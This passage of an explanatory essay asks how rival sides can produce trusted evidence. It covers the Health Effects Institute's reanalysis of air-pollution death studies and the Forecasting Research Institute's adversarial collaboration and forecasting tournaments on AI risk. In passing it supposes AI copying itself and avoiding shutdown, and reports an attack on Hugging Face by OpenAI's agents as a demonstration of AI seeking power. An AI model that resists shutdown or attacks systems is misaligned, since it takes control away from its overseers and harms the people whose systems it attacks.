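| Safe harbour | Public products and APIs | Nobody, if the law guarantees it | Whatever the researcher publishes |
| EU data access | Platform data about risks to society | The regulator | The researcher's results |
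| Subpoena | Documents and testimony | A court | Often nothing unless there is a case or settlement |

Investigators with subpoenas look for broken laws, so they may not collect what a researcher needs to calculate a rate of harm. For example, the American order on driverless cars compels companies to report crashes but not mileage. The Federal Trade Commission can't freely publish what it collects, because American law protects trade secrets and material from its investigations.

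Governments can also stop their own checkers from publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government implemented an executive order. If the report is right, CAISI could keep testing models without the public learning the results.

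## Can opponents produce one number together?

Opponents can give disputed data to an analyst they both accept, instead of fighting over access to it, or they can design a study together. In the United States, this approach settled much of a bitter argument over two estimates of deaths from air pollution. When forecasters tried something similar with the risk of an AI catastrophe, the two sides disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

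### An institute that both sides pay for

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the American motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. Each has usually paid about half of its budget, so the institute doesn't depend wholly on either. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The sponsors approve board members, but nobody affiliated with a sponsor may sit on the board or the scientific committees.

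The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how two committees handle each study. The research committee chooses which studies to fund and follows their progress. Because people who picked a study may want it to succeed, a review committee that had no part in choosing it judges the final report. This committee sends the report to outside referees, asks for revisions and writes a critical commentary, which the institute publishes with the study. Outside auditors also check the data midway through any study that regulators are likely to use.

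Sponsors can suggest topics, but the committees set the priorities. The institute publishes all results and doesn't recommend policies. Staying out of policy probably helps keep both sponsors paying, since the EPA and carmakers often want different rules.

### Six cities and half a million people

Two studies linked deaths to fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study, published in 1995, followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities. Among the 50 cities with data on fine particles, it found a death rate 17% higher in the most polluted than in the least polluted.

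In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set new limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress challenged the studies. Some scientists suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking or lack of exercise, which could have made pollution look deadlier than it was. Others pointed out that the pollution readings covered only one to nine years, too short to show people's long-term exposure. Critics also demanded the raw data because taxpayers had helped pay for it, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

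Harvard offered the institute access to its data in April 1997, and the American Cancer Society later did the same. The institute appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee a reanalysis. The panel held a workshop for 75 people, including the original researchers and their critics, to decide which questions mattered. Thirteen teams then applied to do the work. The panel checked them for ties to the original researchers, a role in writing the EPA's scientific review, and research meant to support one side's position on the new limits. It picked a team from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski.

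A written agreement let Krewski's team use the confidential records at a secure computing facility and required it to return or dispose of them afterwards. The original researchers explained their methods and could publish a reply, but they took no part in the analysis. The team also presented its plan for public comment, so both camps helped choose the questions before anyone knew the answers, and neither controlled the calculations.

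| Death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted | Original study | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 1.17 | 1.18 |

These figures come from the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). Krewski's team used the same data and methods as the original researchers, so the figures mainly show that the original researchers calculated correctly. The team also audited a sample of the records and found a few errors that made no material difference. It couldn't audit the American Cancer Society study's pollution readings, so it built its own set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

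The team then tested the critics' objections. Adjusting for exercise, lung function and marital status changed the results little. Allowing for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study substantially weakened the link between pollution and deaths, though the link remained statistically significant. In the American Cancer Society data, the link also weakened after the team adjusted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and for the similarity of neighbouring cities. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. It could not determine whether the risk rises in a straight line as pollution increases.

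The two studies also found effects of different sizes. The cleanest and dirtiest cities differed by 18.6 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre in the Harvard study and 24.5 in the other. If each extra microgram raises the death rate by a constant percentage, the reanalysed ratios imply an increase of about 14% per 10 micrograms in the Harvard study and 7% in the other. Chance may explain some of the difference, since the Harvard estimate comes from only six cities.

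### After the reanalysis

Fox News' opinion article *The EPA's Secret Science* still objected that the American Cancer Society had used 70,000 untrained volunteers to question their friends, family and neighbours. It also pointed out that heavy exercisers in the data died at the same rate as people who didn't exercise, which suggests that the exercise answers were unreliable. The objection is fair because adjusting for a badly measured factor doesn't fully remove its influence. But poor exercise data could create a false link with pollution only if people in dirtier cities actually exercised less.

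*Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012) describes more technical criticisms, including that the studies had few observations at or below the legal limits. Later research addressed some of these criticisms. According to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009), an extended analysis of the American Cancer Society data confirmed the risk. In 2017, Harvard researchers using Medicare records found that fine particles raised death rates even below the national limit. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* notes that Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had nevertheless revived the charge of "secret science".

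The reanalysis gave both sides good reason to accept the original calculations, but no one was obliged to use them. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits.

The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* shows that the EPA still supplied about 56% of the institute's $13.3 million income in the year to June 2025, and industry about 40%. But most of the EPA's money was for contracts on energy research, and its grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received. In September 2025 the EPA awarded it a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of government awards. That averages $3 million a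 year, which is more than $2.2 million but well below $4.3 million. If one sponsor withdraws its money in anger, joint funding protects the institute only if the other can cover the loss.

The sponsors have also become more varied. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* lists ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) alongside the vehicle makers.

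### How adversarial collaboration works

The Krewski team did the pollution analysis on behalf of people who disagreed. In an adversarial collaboration, an approach that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, the opponents do the work themselves. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The opponents agree in advance on the method and on which results would count against each side, then publish the outcome together.

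*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether people's politics affect how readily they change their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers registered two studies in advance and ran them with 6,181 people in the United States. They could do this because they agreed on a way to measure rigidity and could collect the data themselves.

In many disputes, the opponents may be unable to agree on a test, or may settle for one too mild to embarrass anyone. People who volunteer to work with an opponent may be more moderate than others in their camp, who can reject the result. The losing side can also object to the test after seeing the result. Agreeing on the plan in advance makes that objection less credible but doesn't prevent it.

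### Twenty-two people and one catastrophe

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried the method on AI. It recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought this very unlikely. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group were all specialists in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

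The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and on video calls, and revising their forecasts. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports these medians.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
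| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The worried group's forecast was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Little of that small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

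Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They also agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

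These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The two groups couldn't test either assumption in eight weeks of discussion.

The two groups also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% would lower it to 6.2% if a certain event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. That event would be a useful crux, even if they gave it only a 20% chance of happening. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would report that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.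 But on average they expected the answer to shrink the gap between their forecasts, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

Most of the sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group's were mostly about whether researchers could make AI safe. Evidence that persuaded one group might therefore not persuade the other. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is at least close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

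Their medians don't necessarily represent the views of the two camps as a whole. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped pick the worried participants. The typical sceptic also spent 80 hours on the work, while the typical worried participant spent only 31.

This effort failed where the pollution reanalysis succeeded, probably mainly because it lacked data. Krewski's team could count deaths in cities with different levels of pollution, but there are no other worlds with powerful AI to compare with ours. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't, and the two groups couldn't agree where to find it.

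### Can a forecasting record break the tie?

If opponents can't agree on a forecast, readers might trust whoever has predicted other things well. The Forecasting Research Institute had already gathered the data to try this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how badly both groups underestimated AI.

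| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition maths | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

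The specialists did better here, but this is limited evidence that they are better forecasters. Each outcome was two to four times as likely on the specialists' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply these ratios, and the whole set would be about 65 times as likely on the specialists' forecasts. But all four happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

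Specialists also expected faster progress in clean technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends.

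Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so readers can't use these scores to choose between someone who fears a catastrophe and someone who doesn't.

Even a clearer winner would not have settled the matter. Fast progress on maths tests is some evidence against the view that AI will take centuries to displace humans, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a powerful AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

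Small probabilities are also very hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 38 independent disasters that really have a 1% chance each. There is a 68% probability that none will happen, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten will usually have a perfect record. Forecasters who assume that things will stay the same also score better in quiet years, and the two sides disagree about that assumption.

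Waiting won't help much either. A catastrophe might leave nobody to check the forecasts, and years without one would be only weak evidence for the sceptics. Suppose a reader thinks the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are equally likely to be right, and that the worried group's risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. If nothing terrible has happened by 2030, the reader should put the chance that the sceptics are right at about 50.5%. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the figure rises only to 56%, because the worried group also gave that outcome an 80% chance.

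### Better panels and wider ranges

Some newer projects question the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks how each expert's forecasts change. This may show which experts respond sensibly to new evidence, which a survey can't show if different people answer each time. The institute has also run panels on whether AI could help people make biological weapons.

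Repeated surveys have already recorded a large change in researchers' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the date moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Sceptics note that people have long put AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 date fits that habit, but the earlier one was 43 years away, so habit can't be the whole explanation.

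More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and specialists at 9%. Results like this should make it easier to judge who understands the pace of AI, but they won't include any catastrophes to score forecasts against.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a single probability is often the wrong tool. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you can't see, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET recommends reporting both figures, which it calls Belief and Plausibility, because ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. This is more honest than pretending to know the hidden faces, but less helpful to a government deciding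 how much to spend on prevention, since a range from nearly zero to 20% could justify very different budgets.

### What a consensus report can certify

The International AI Safety Report brings experts together without requiring them to agree on one number. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, including an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. They summarise published research and don't recommend policies.

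A body like this can certify what researchers have found, how good the evidence is and whether most specialists accept it. It can also stop either side from presenting a disputed claim as settled. The 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It was right not to average these opinions into a probability, because we can learn so little from the forecasters' records.

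The report also depends on what others choose to publish. Bengio added a note to the first edition about OpenAI's o3 because the company announced the model's results after the experts had finished writing. The experts have since issued shorter updates between editions, but they can't assess test results that a developer hasn't released.
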